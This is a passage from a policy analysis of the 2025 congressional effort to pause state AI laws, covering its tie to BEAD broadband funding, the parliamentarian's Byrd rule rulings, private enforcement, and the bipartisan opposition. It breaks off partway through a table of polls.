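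Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress has good reason to override an outlier state's rule when it is flawed and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. Vermont's 2014 labeling law for genetically modified food met that test. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws that would take effect once enough other states joined, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Colorado's AI act arguably had flaws, and the state's governor had reservations about it, but it was not spreading. Texas, which had seemed the most likely state to follow, cut its bill down before passing it in June 2025. The final law mainly clarifies that existing discrimination law applies to AI, forbids intentionally using AI to violate constitutional rights, and requires state agencies to disclose their use of AI.

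The history of car emissions rules also suggests that an industry can tolerate one state with its own standard. Carmakers adapted to one standard for California and another for the rest of the country. They asked for national rules only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own.

### China and the European example

Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that "we're in a race with China to lead the future of artificial intelligence." In Kelly's view, state-by-state rules would slow the country down. Obernolte called a patchwork of state laws "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI", according to KQED. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned of "50 different states hyper-regulating AI" and said this had national security implications.

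Cruz gave the fullest version of this argument when he opened the May 8 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He argued that a country leads in AI by inventing the technology and then getting people to use it, and that regulation slows both. He used Europe as a cautionary example, saying that the American and European economies were virtually the same size in 1993, that America's was now more than 50 percent larger, and that European firms received only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI startups. He said President Biden's executive order on AI had followed Europe's approach, and that state legislatures were now copying Biden.

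None of these figures measures the effect of a state law. Cruz attributed the American lead over Europe to technology and to the shale boom, which has nothing to do with internet regulation. He also counted more than $1 trillion in new AI projects in the United States that year, while state legislatures were considering hundreds of AI bills. That much investment is hardly a sign that the industry was pulling back, though it might have been higher without those bills, and state rules may hurt data centers less than startups.

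Critics also disputed that less regulation leads to faster progress. Goodman (2025) argued in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* that rules can speed adoption by giving customers confidence, as they did with cars and medicines. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, agreed that innovation serves American interests but told The Texas Tribune that earlier laws that put it first, such as free trade agreements, "had consequences for the American people".

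The China argument also applies to far fewer state laws than the moratorium would have blocked. Strict rules on developing models could plausibly slow American labs, but it is much harder to see how a state law on AI-generated political ads would help China.

### Time for Congress to act

Many backers said they wanted regulation, but from the federal government. Richards wrote that the ten-year moratorium would give Congress time to develop a single federal framework. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it a compromise that put "getting regulation right over getting it fast". Thierer argued that consumer, civil rights and product liability laws would still protect people in the meantime. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which had said in 2024 that the state's existing laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other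 context".

Critics mainly replied that Congress offered no federal rules in exchange. The blogger thezvi wrote in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that it would be one thing to override state laws while passing a light federal regime, and another "to have your offer be nothing". *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (RealClearMarkets, 2025) similarly argued that preemption would be easier to understand if Congress were on its way to a framework. The House's ten-year moratorium set no deadline for one. Alvarez pointed out that large language models had not existed ten years earlier.

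Some of the moratorium's supporters gave reasons to doubt that a federal standard would follow. At the May 8 hearing, Cruz said America could not let regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", choke innovation, and compared federal guidance documents to something out of Orwell. He promised a bill that would create a "regulatory sandbox" to remove barriers to AI. Alvarez also accused technology companies of opposing serious federal privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules. The industry had spent years seeking a privacy law that overrode state laws, so it probably objected to strict federal rules rather than to federal rules in general.

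A moratorium might have made a federal standard less likely. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress tends to act when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. Food manufacturers lobbied for national nutrition labels in the late 1980s because many states were considering their own, and they got a tough federal rule that states could enforce but not change. The House ban would have removed that fear for ten years. AI companies would have had little reason to accept a federal law, and Congress would have been under less pressure to write one.

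Obernolte still defended the moratorium in February 2026, saying it was "very misunderstood" and never meant as a long-term solution, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a ‘give and take’* (2026) reported that the following month Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had voted to remove the moratorium, praised a newer White House framework because in it the administration asked Congress "to put down a federal standard" as well as saying no to state laws.

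### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

Congress had paused state action on a new technology before. Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, wanted Congress to preempt state AI regulation "like they did internet taxes", and Cruz cited the same precedent on May 8.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and local governments for three years from putting new taxes on internet access, such as a sales tax on a household's monthly bill, and from placing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online sales. A bookstore's website, for example, could not face a higher rate than its shop. Congress extended the moratorium eight times and then, in 2016, made the ban on access taxes permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016).

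The House ban used the same words that open the 1998 Internet Tax Freedom Act, "No State or political subdivision thereof may" (Multistate Tax Commission, *Internet Tax Freedom Act*, 2023). Both measures also let states apply general rules to the new technology if they treated it like older equivalents.

But the differences between the two moratoriums matter more. Goodman points out that a tax is well defined, while the House ban covered nearly all regulation of a loosely defined technology, and that ten years, unlike three, is not a plausible period for learning about a technology. Internet transactions were also plainly interstate, whereas a Tennessee company might sell AI software only to Tennessee schools. The 1998 act let thirteen states that already taxed internet access continue doing so, but the House ban made no exception for existing laws.

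The two measures also differ in their effects. A ban on taxing internet access costs states and localities revenue. One estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service puts the loss at up to $6.5 billion a year, assuming every state and locality would otherwise have taxed access. A ban on state AI regulation would leave residents without protection from a harm unless another law covered it.

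Cruz overstated the precedent in two ways. He told the hearing that Congress had passed a "10-year" tax moratorium in 1998, when it had passed a three-year one. He also credited the moratorium, along with deregulation, for five straight years of record productivity gains and investment growth by 2000, but most of those years came before the act took effect in October 1998. The moratorium also never ended, which weakens the assurance that a pause is temporary.

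### The companies for and against

In its March 2025 proposals for the government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for protection from state AI bills (Fortune, 2025). By June, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt a ten-year ban on state AI rules, according to a Financial Times report summarized in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Chip Pickering, who runs the trade association INCOMPAS, lobbied on behalf of its members, which include all four companies.

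Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that the companies mostly left the public argument to such groups. Microsoft was an exception. Its head of US government affairs, Fred Humphries, warned on the record of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the ban a top priority. On June 25 its co-founder Marc Andreessen shared posts supporting it, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, urged Republicans to keep it.

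*Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* (Bellan and Zeff, 2025) also lists Altman among the supporters. His testimony had been a little different, since he asked for "one federal framework that is light touch", which the moratorium did not contain. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, told the same hearing that she would welcome an "aligned federal approach with really thoughtful regulation".

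Dario Amodei of Anthropic was the most prominent AI executive to oppose the moratorium. In a June 2025 New York Times essay, he called a ten-year moratorium too blunt for such a fast-changing technology and proposed a federal transparency standard for AI companies instead.

### The White House before and after the vote

Trump's advisers publicly supported the moratorium. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in early June that a patchwork of state laws had "significant downsides" and that a national standard would help smaller companies. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called the moratorium the "correct small government position". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on social media on June 25 that the moratorium was essential to staying ahead of America's adversaries.

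It is less clear how hard the White House pressed senators in private. On the day of Lutnick's post, a spokesperson for Kratsios's office told Bloomberg Government that the office had "not been involved" in conversations about the bill. Three days later, Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that "the White House is involved as we speak" and that few Republicans would be eager to defy Trump. Both statements could be true, because Kratsios's office is only one part of the White House. Cruz also had a motive to publicize the president's backing, because he was trying to hold Republican votes. After the defeat, Bloomberg Government wrote that White House officials had "pushed the measure", which supports Cruz's account but doesn't show what they did.

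The evidence for Trump's view before the vote is second-hand. According to IAPP, Cruz told the Senate that the president had called the five-year compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn "a terrific agreement". This suggests that Trump approved of the compromise, but not that he had campaigned for it.

The administration kept pursuing preemption after July 1. Its AI Action Plan, published later that month, endorsed a more limited version. On July 30, Kratsios urged Congress to find a workable way to override state AI laws and conceded that the executive branch could take only "pretty niche" action by itself (Whitford, 2025, *US AI policy lead Kratsios urges Congress to preempt state laws*).

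## How the Senate tied the moratorium to broadband money

The House ban had little chance in the Senate as it stood because it neither spent nor raised money. In 2015 the Byrd rule had stopped a repeal of health insurance mandates even though the repeal would have saved $147 billion. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the Senate in early June that he would challenge the AI ban under the same rule, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package*. Majority Leader John Thune said "we'll see" when reporters asked whether the provision would survive.

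Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tried to save the moratorium by making it a condition of federal grants. The Byrd rule allows a bill to change the "terms and conditions" of federal spending, and a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws in return for new money could count as one of those terms. Cruz needed most of June to find wording that the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, would accept, and the revisions made the moratorium progressively less binding on the states.

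### The June 5 text

Cruz published his first version on June 5, as section 0012 of the committee's part of the budget bill. It amended the law that created BEAD, adding $500 million to the program and letting states spend BEAD money on infrastructure for AI as well as broadband. The full text is in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025).

Subsection (q) of the committee's text kept the moratorium. It barred every "eligible entity", the program's term for a state or territory, from enforcing its AI laws for ten years, whether or not it wanted the new money. The wording was almost the same as in the House ban. Roll Call incorrectly reported that the committee had replaced the moratorium with a funding condition.

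The funding provisions were penalties on top of that ban. Under subsection (p), a state that broke the moratorium could receive no further BEAD commitments. Under subsection (g), the Commerce Department could also take back money it had already committed, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) pointed out the next day. The Center for American Progress's *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) describes this first draft as standalone preemption, much like the House version, and therefore unlikely to survive the Byrd rule.

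Cruz's text also made the exception for generally applicable laws easier for states to use. It no longer required such a law to treat AI like comparable systems, and it gave "a body of common law" as an example of one.

But the Senate text had no exemption for laws with criminal penalties. To keep using their state's 2025 law on synthetic content, Virginia prosecutors would have had to argue that it was generally applicable, or that it regulated what people did with AI rather than AI itself. The omission did close a loophole, since a state could no longer save an AI rule by making violations a minor crime.

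It is unclear whether Cruz's staff left out the criminal exemption on purpose. They seem to have combined the two House versions. The phrase about interstate commerce comes from the text the House passed, while the definition of an AI system matches the committee's May 11 draft, which also lacked the exemption.

The Commerce Committee had not debated any of this. In a June 11 letter that the committee published, members asked Cruz to hold a formal drafting session on the bill and objected to "fast tracking these significant policies through a partisan floor process".

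### The text that the parliamentarian cleared

MacDonough ruled that a revised version satisfied the Byrd rule, and the decision became public on June 21, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025). Inside Global Tech (2025) called it a surprise.

Axios (2025), which saw the revised text, reported on June 23 that it replaced the term "moratorium" with "temporary pause". The pause still lasted ten years. The revision also made a more important change, binding only states for which the government obligated BEAD money after the bill became law. This eased the constitutional objection from *Murphy v. NCAA*, because states would be agreeing to a condition rather than following an order.

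The revision also set aside $25 million of the new $500 million for the Commerce Department to negotiate master services agreements, which are bulk-purchase deals for AI infrastructure. People familiar with the review told Axios that this money helped the provision pass. Democratic committee staff similarly pointed to new Congressional Budget Office estimates showing that parts of the section would have a small effect on the budget. A small effect cannot have been enough by itself, because the Byrd rule weighs the budget effect against the policy effect. The new link between the grant and the pause probably mattered more.

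Cruz published the text on June 25. Its main parts worked as follows:

- Subsection (q) contained the pause. If the Commerce Department obligated BEAD money to a state after enactment, that state could not enforce laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ten years ran from the bill's enactment, whatever the date of the grant.
- Subsection (p) controlled new commitments of money. It prohibited obligating BEAD funds "for expenditures of" a state, a locality "or any other subgrantee" that was not complying with the pause. A subgrantee is an organization to which a state passes on its grant, usually an internet provider.
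- Subsection (g) contained the penalty. The Commerce Department could deobligate "grant funds awarded to" a state that broke the pause.
- A reporting clause required states to certify, in the regular reports they already owed on their BEAD grants, that they were complying.

Another subsection, (r), required states to certify that their subgrantees were using the master services agreements or getting terms at least as cost-effective. The Center for American Progress considered this a fairly trivial requirement.

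### The dispute over the $42.45 billion

Cruz presented the pause as voluntary. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) quotes a committee press release saying that a state would have to accept the pause "if-and only if" it chose to take a share of the new $500 million. This argument depends on the Commerce Department having already obligated the original $42.45 billion to the states, which left only the new money to obligate after enactment. Cruz's office said the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this reading. But the budget office estimates what bills cost, and its view would not have bound the Commerce Department or a court.

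Senator Maria Cantwell replied that the text held "$42 billion in BEAD funding hostage". The main support for her position is subsection (g). In *The AI Moratorium*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) explained that the subsection covered all "grant funds", regardless of when Congress had provided them. A state that took any of the new money and later broke the pause, even unintentionally, could therefore lose its whole BEAD grant. They considered the wording unambiguous on this point.

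Bullock and Arnold saw a less direct risk for a state that refused the new money. The Commerce Department could also deobligate a state's grant for poor performance or wasteful spending, using standards it set itself. If the department later offered that money back, the offer would be a new obligation, and the pause would be a condition of accepting it.

Cantwell and the Center for American Progress went further, arguing that the pause could reach a state that had taken no new money and lost none of its old money. The Commerce Department had committed funds to the states, but the states had not yet committed them to internet providers. If "obligated" in subsection (p) also covered this second step, a state would have to comply with the pause before signing any broadband contract. The reporting clause supported this reading because it applied to every state in the program.

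This reading stretches the text. Subsection (q) bound only states that received a new obligation, and subsection (p) required compliance with the pause "as applicable". A state that had refused the new money could reasonably say that the pause did not apply to it and certify compliance on that basis. The Center for American Progress answered that if the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, rejected the certificate, the state could not spend its grant and would have little choice but to sue.

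Such a lawsuit would have been hard to win. *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (Weiner, 2025), written by NTIA's former chief counsel, explains that the agency's BEAD decisions are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court. Judges review them under a standard that is harder for challengers to meet. NTIA could also attach new conditions when it approved a state's final spending plan. Arielle Roth, a former Cruz staffer, was awaiting Senate confirmation to lead the agency.

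Weiner also noted that if Cruz wanted the condition to cover only the new money, the drafters could easily have added a cross-reference to the subsection that provided it. Instead, they wrote "amounts made available to carry out this section", and "this section" is the whole BEAD law.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made Cruz's assurances harder to believe. On the day Cruz published the text, Lutnick wrote that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws" by creating a single national standard. The Center for American Progress noted that this was plausible only if every state had to accept the pause to get its broadband money. Lutnick may have been exaggerating, but his department would have decided how to apply the wording.

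On the most natural reading of the June 25 text, a state could refuse the new money and keep enforcing its AI laws, as Cruz said. But he was wrong to suggest that only $500 million was at stake, because a state that accepted the money would put its entire grant at risk.

### Utah's $317 million

Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, used Utah to show how the provision might work. The Commerce Department had obligated $317 million to Utah, about 0.75 percent of the BEAD total, and Utah had a law requiring some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. Cantwell assumed that the state did not want any of the new money and set out these steps:

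1. Utah would still have to certify in its BEAD reports that it was complying with the pause.
2. Until it did so, subsection (p) would stop it from committing any of its $317 million to internet providers.
3. If Utah kept enforcing its AI law, the Commerce Department could deobligate the $317 million under subsection (g).
4. The department could then offer the money back with the pause attached.
5. If Utah refused those terms, the money could go only to states that had accepted the pause.

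The second and third steps are doubtful because they assume that the pause applied to a state that had turned down the new money. The fourth and fifth follow more easily once the department finds a reason to take the money back, and a finding of poor performance would be enough.

The risk is much clearer if Utah accepts. After the $25 million set-aside, $475 million of the new money would be left for the states. If the Commerce Department divided it in the same proportions as the original program, Utah would get about $3.5 million. In return, the state would have to stop enforcing its disclosure law until 2035. If it enforced the law anyway, it could lose the original $317 million too, almost 90 times what it had gained.

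On those terms, a cautious state would turn the money down, and the pause would have no effect there. The pause could reach most of the country only if states feared that their original grants would be at risk even if they refused the new money. The disputed wording in subsection (p) might have given them that fear.

### The reopened review and the June 27 ruling

MacDonough's approval lasted a few days. On June 26 Cantwell told Axios that "last night they said they had to re-write it" (*Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*). Senator Josh Hawley, who opposed the provision, called the new review "unusual but wonderful." One person familiar with the matter said the problem was that the text did not make clear which money the pause depended on. Cruz's spokesperson would not discuss private consultations with the parliamentarian and warned Democrats not to "wishcast in public."

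Under the Byrd rule, it mattered whether the condition covered only the new $500 million or also the $42.45 billion that Congress had provided in 2021. A condition on the new money is a term of spending that the bill itself creates. But adding one to the 2021 money could have changed AI policy in every state without changing how much the federal government spent.

On June 27 Senate Democrats announced that MacDonough would allow the pause to stay in the bill "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*. Republicans then released a new draft of the whole budget bill. The Center for American Progress found that the draft dealt with nearly every problem the group had raised about the original BEAD money, but it still worried about the phrase that introduced the $500 million, "in addition to any amounts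 otherwise appropriated to the Program". That concern seems slight, because the phrase distinguishes the new money from the old.

The ruling kept the pause in the bill but greatly weakened it. Even for Texas, which had the largest BEAD allocation, a proportional share of the new money would have been only about $37 million. States that cared about their AI laws, such as Colorado and California, could have refused the money and kept enforcing them, so the bill would not have produced the single national standard that Lutnick had promised.

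### Lawsuits by AI companies

Bullock and Arnold also thought that private companies could probably enforce the pause. Some commentators had assumed that only the Commerce Department could do so, by withholding money, and that the Secretary could decide how strict to be.

The argument starts from the wording of subsection (q), which provided that no state covered by the pause "may enforce" its AI laws. The subsection also told the department to withdraw money from a state that enforced them, but neither the bill nor the existing BEAD law made the loss of funding the only remedy. The Airline Deregulation Act uses similar language about state laws on air fares, and courts have let private parties sue under it to stop states from enforcing such laws. The case cited is *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1992.

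*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) described two ways a company could use the pause. A company that expected a state to sue it under an AI law could first ask a federal court to declare that the state could not enforce the law. A company that had already been sued could raise the pause as a defense. It would do so in state court if it was based in that state, while an out-of-state company could have the case moved to federal court. Either court could throw out the state's claims.

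The comparison with airlines is inexact because the airline law binds every state directly, whereas the revised pause would have bound a state only after it received federal money. A court might have treated the pause as a promise to the Commerce Department that only the department could enforce. Still, the words "may enforce" did not fit a simple funding condition well, and the paper's "probably" seems about right.

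Private lawsuits would have made the pause much harder for states to leave. A state that breaks an ordinary grant condition can keep its policy and give up the money. If companies could sue, a state that had taken a few million dollars in 2025 might be unable to enforce its AI laws until 2035, even if it was willing to pay the money back. That choice would also bind later governors and legislatures, as well as the state's cities and counties. Companies could sue even if the Commerce Department declined to act.

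This also made the provision harder to defend under the Byrd rule. Arnold and Bullock accepted that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws was a valid condition of a grant. But a company's right to block a state law in court is not part of the bargain between the state and the Commerce Department. The company neither gives nor receives the grant, and it might sue years after the state has taken the money. Arnold and Bullock concluded that such a right could not be a necessary term or condition of the spending. As a simple fix, they suggested specifying that the pause could be enforced only by denying or withdrawing the new BEAD money.

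### What remained unfixed on June 30

Arnold and Bullock wrote their analysis as a private memo on June 26 and published it a few days later. They added a note that both problems they had found, the reach into existing BEAD funds and the private lawsuits, still applied to the bill as of 2:50 p.m. on June 30. By then Cruz had agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn on a five-year compromise, which had the same two problems.

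The compromise text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, only partly fixed the first problem. Subsections (p) and (q) refer specifically to the new $500 million, as Weiner had suggested, so a state that refused this money was clearly outside the pause. But subsection (g) still let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from a state that took new money and then broke the pause, without limiting the withdrawal to the new funds. Utah could still have lost $317 million after accepting about $3.5 million.

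Cruz's office did not really dispute this. It said states could lose existing BEAD money only if they had taken the extra funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with a ruling that the conditions could apply only to the new $500 million. Republicans could have answered that losing the old money was just the penalty for breaking a promise the state had made in exchange for new money. But a penalty that large is a strong reason to comply, and nearly all of it would have come from money Congress had provided in 2021.

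The drafters had not addressed private lawsuits. Subsection (q) still provided, in effect, that states "may not" enforce the laws it covered, and no clause made the loss of funding the only remedy. The exemption for criminal laws was also still missing.

On June 30, Cantwell further objected that Lutnick could distribute the $500 million as part of each state's regular BEAD allocation and then refuse to approve any broadband plan that left it out. States were already rushing to submit new plans by September 4, so they would have had little time to resist. Cruz's office replied that she was "still wrong". The compromise text has no clause letting the Commerce Department force the new money on a state, but it also does not guarantee states the right to refuse it.

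## Who opposed the moratorium and why Republicans split

The broadband condition got the moratorium past the parliamentarian, but a simple majority of senators could still remove it during the vote-a-rama. Democrats and the independents who caucus with them held 47 seats, so if they stayed united they needed only four Republican votes.

### Four votes in the Senate and one in the House

By late June, the moratorium's opponents appeared to have exactly the four Republican senators they needed to delete it. IAPP counted four vocal opponents among Republican senators, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Nguyen's *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws* names Susan Collins of Maine, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky as other early defectors. With all four, the amendment to delete the moratorium would pass 51 to 49, but with only three it would fail on a 50-50 tie. Cruz could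 therefore save the moratorium by winning back one senator, which helps explain why he made a deal with Blackburn on the last weekend of June.

These senators risked little by defecting, because they could vote to delete the AI provision and still vote for Trump's tax cuts. Defeating the whole bill would have taken four Republican votes, since Vice President JD Vance could break a tie. Party leaders were already short of votes, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that they spent the final night negotiating with Lisa Murkowski of Alaska over food aid and with three senators who wanted deeper spending cuts. That left Majority Leader John Thune with few votes to risk in another fight over AI.

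The House had passed the budget bill by one vote in May, and any Senate change would require the House to vote again. On June 5, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene told a House hearing that she would vote no the second time "because of this clause", according to The Hill's *Greene says she'll vote no on 'big, beautiful bill'*. Her switch would have defeated the bill by one vote if no other votes changed, but only 429 members had voted yes or no in May, so better attendance could have changed the result. Leaders may also have doubted that she would vote against the bill, because she supported its tax and border measures.

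Speaker Mike Johnson refused to drop the provision for Greene. He told The Daily Signal that some of the analysis behind it was classified, and that Trump supported it "in its current form". Johnson also said Congress would pass federal rules. Greene replied that she hadn't read any such bill and would not "destroy federalism" in return for a promise.

### State officials

Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in mid-May, days after the House ban appeared. They warned that it would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws, some many years old, including laws that let consumers opt out of certain automated decisions. *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI* (Gorecki, Chun and Singer, 2025) points out that attorneys general had earlier recommended a federal framework that would focus on high-risk systems and let the states share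 in enforcement. They were willing to accept federal rules, but the House ban offered none and would have taken away their power to enforce the states' own.

State attorneys general could give a Republican senator support from home. On June 18, Blackburn and Senator Maria Cantwell held a joint press briefing with their states' attorneys general, Republican Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Democrat Nick Brown of Washington, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025).

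Republican leaders had a harder time dismissing the governors' letter. On June 27, seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, asked Thune and Johnson to remove the provision from a bill the governors otherwise praised. The governors cited Arkansas laws against sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's disclosure law, and objected to suspending such protections while waiting for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. They agreed that competition with China mattered, and noted that states had already barred companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party from owning farmland and land near military bases.

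The signers included the governors of South Dakota and Louisiana, the home states of Thune and Johnson, and of Tennessee and Missouri, the home states of Blackburn and Hawley. The governors overstated the provision's effect when they wrote that it would strip every state of the right to regulate AI "in any way". Under the text Cruz had published two days earlier, a state could probably keep its laws by refusing the new broadband money.

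Earlier, on June 3, 260 state legislators from all 50 states had sent Congress a letter urging it to drop the ban. The group consisted of 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. The letter shows that opposition crossed party lines, but not how common it was, since the country has more than 7,000 state legislators. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had worked at Google for five years, called a decade "a lifetime in technology" in remarks reported by Pluribus News. Texas State Senator Angela Paxton, also a Republican, wrote to her state's U.S. senators, Cruz and John Cornyn, asking them to remove the provision.

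Local governments objected to the broadband condition as well as the moratorium. In a June 26 letter, NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, and groups representing counties, cities and mayors argued that the condition would hurt rural communities most, since they depend on such funds for services like telemedicine and distance learning. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators also disliked putting popular internet grants at risk, and that they valued their states' AI laws. Linking the moratorium to broadband had kept it in the bill but gave Republicans a new reason to oppose it.

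### Advocacy groups, unions and Democrats

Groups concerned with children's safety were among the first to organize. On May 21, Common Sense Media (2025) and three other groups led a coalition of 77 organizations against the House ban. A petition from several of the opposing groups had more than 60,000 signatures by late June, PYMNTS reported. Their case drew on specific state laws. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* cites a Utah law that stops mental health chatbots from advertising to their users. It also cites laws requiring AI "companions", chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, to disclose that they are not human.

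The wider coalition included groups that rarely campaign together. The Markup reported that the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals all opposed the moratorium. Civil rights groups worried about AI systems that deny people health care. This range mattered because Republican senators who would ignore a union or a civil rights group might still listen to evangelicals.

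Trial lawyers made the most sweeping claims. The American Association for Justice, which represents them, argued in *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that a self-driving car could go 90 miles an hour through a school zone without breaking any enforceable state law. That is unlikely, because a speed limit applies to every vehicle and a court would probably not treat it as a law regulating AI. Gorecki and her colleagues thought the ban was not meant to reach general laws like this. The association argued more convincingly that the House ban's test of comparable functions may have nothing to compare AI with, because AI often replaces a person rather than another system. Trial lawyers also had a financial interest in opposing the ban, since they would lose work if it blocked lawsuits.

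Unions focused on jobs. The ILWU (2025), a union of more than 40,000 port and warehouse workers, objected that the moratorium would stop states from protecting workers from automation. The AFL-CIO (2025), the main federation of American unions, urged senators on June 30 to support an amendment by Cantwell and Senator Edward Markey to delete the provision. Musicians already had a state law to defend, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and Blackburn took up their cause in the Senate.

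AI safety groups worked mostly through these broader coalitions. Encode, an AI policy group, helped lead the children's coalition, and Americans for Responsible Innovation publicized the state legislators' letter. That group's president, Brad Carson, said there was "room for a debate" about overriding a targeted set of state laws if Congress also passed a federal framework. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, took a firmer position. Government Technology's *U.S. Senate Votes to Strike Moratorium on AI Regulation* quotes him calling preemption "unacceptable" until Congress had set robust safety rules.

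House Democrats had already voted against the budget bill and could do little more than pressure the Senate. California House Democrats (2025) argued in a June 5 letter that safety rules help innovation by building consumer trust. A week later, Representative April McClain Delaney of Maryland and 26 colleagues called the broadband condition "both coercive and irresponsible". McClain Delaney had helped oversee BEAD in the Biden administration and wanted Congress to consider AI rules in a separate bill, according to Law360's *Commerce Official Turned US Rep. Slams 'Absurd' AI Proposal* (2025). Senate Democrats had more power because they could force a recorded vote. Markey announced on June 10 that he would file an amendment to block the moratorium. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* reported that Hawley was also planning one with Democrats. The effort to delete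 the moratorium therefore had Republican support from early June.

### Why Republicans disagreed

Among Republican opponents, Greene and the governors objected mainly on the grounds of states' rights. Greene accepted that some states would regulate AI heavily, but expected most to pass few rules because their governors wanted the jobs. Paul also objected to federal overreach. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who supported the moratorium, told NOTUS that he liked local control but that for AI it "simply is not workable". His state's governor signed the letter against the provision.

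Distrust of large technology companies was a separate motive. Many conservatives believed that social media companies had suppressed their speech during the COVID-19 pandemic and around elections, and saw no reason to free the same industry from state law. Hawley had long criticized the industry. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's podcast to denounce "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" and urged viewers to call their senators. Davis, who had reason to play up his influence, told AP that he had also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from David Sacks, Howard Lutnick and Cruz. Adam Thierer, who wanted the moratorium to pass, called Republican animus toward Big Tech "the differentiating factor".

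Blackburn's objections were more specific. She argued that the Senate text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy, and she wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She pointed out that the states had acted on these problems while Congress had not. She was the most promising of the four for Cruz to negotiate with, because exemptions could in principle satisfy her but would do little for someone who objected to any federal override.

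Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, combined several of these arguments in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers* (Cochrane, 2025). His most practical concern was that the ban would reach Republican laws on social media. At least 12 states required parental consent or age checks before minors could use these platforms. Like Haykel, Cochrane thought the ban's broad definitions could cover social media feeds, which would put those laws at risk.

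Cochrane still agreed with Cruz about Colorado and California, whose approach he called "European-style" and harmful to small developers. He suggested that Congress override only high-risk bills of that type. Paxton likewise wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with states free to handle problems affecting their own residents. These Republicans opposed the moratorium mainly because it was so broad and offered no federal protections in return, so they might have supported a narrower bill.

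### What the polls measured

Both sides cited polls showing that the public agreed with them. Of the four poll sponsors below, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and the progressive group Demand Progress opposed the moratorium, while TechNet, a technology trade association, favored a single national policy. The polls come from Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025), TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) and *National Tracking Poll* (2025), two surveys by the Institute for Family Studies, and Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025).

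| Sponsor and 2025 date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, published May 29 | 1,022 voters | Support or oppose a budget bill provision preempting state AI regulation for ten years | 59% oppose |
| TechNet, June 3–4 | 2,065 registered voters | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% single policy, 29% states |
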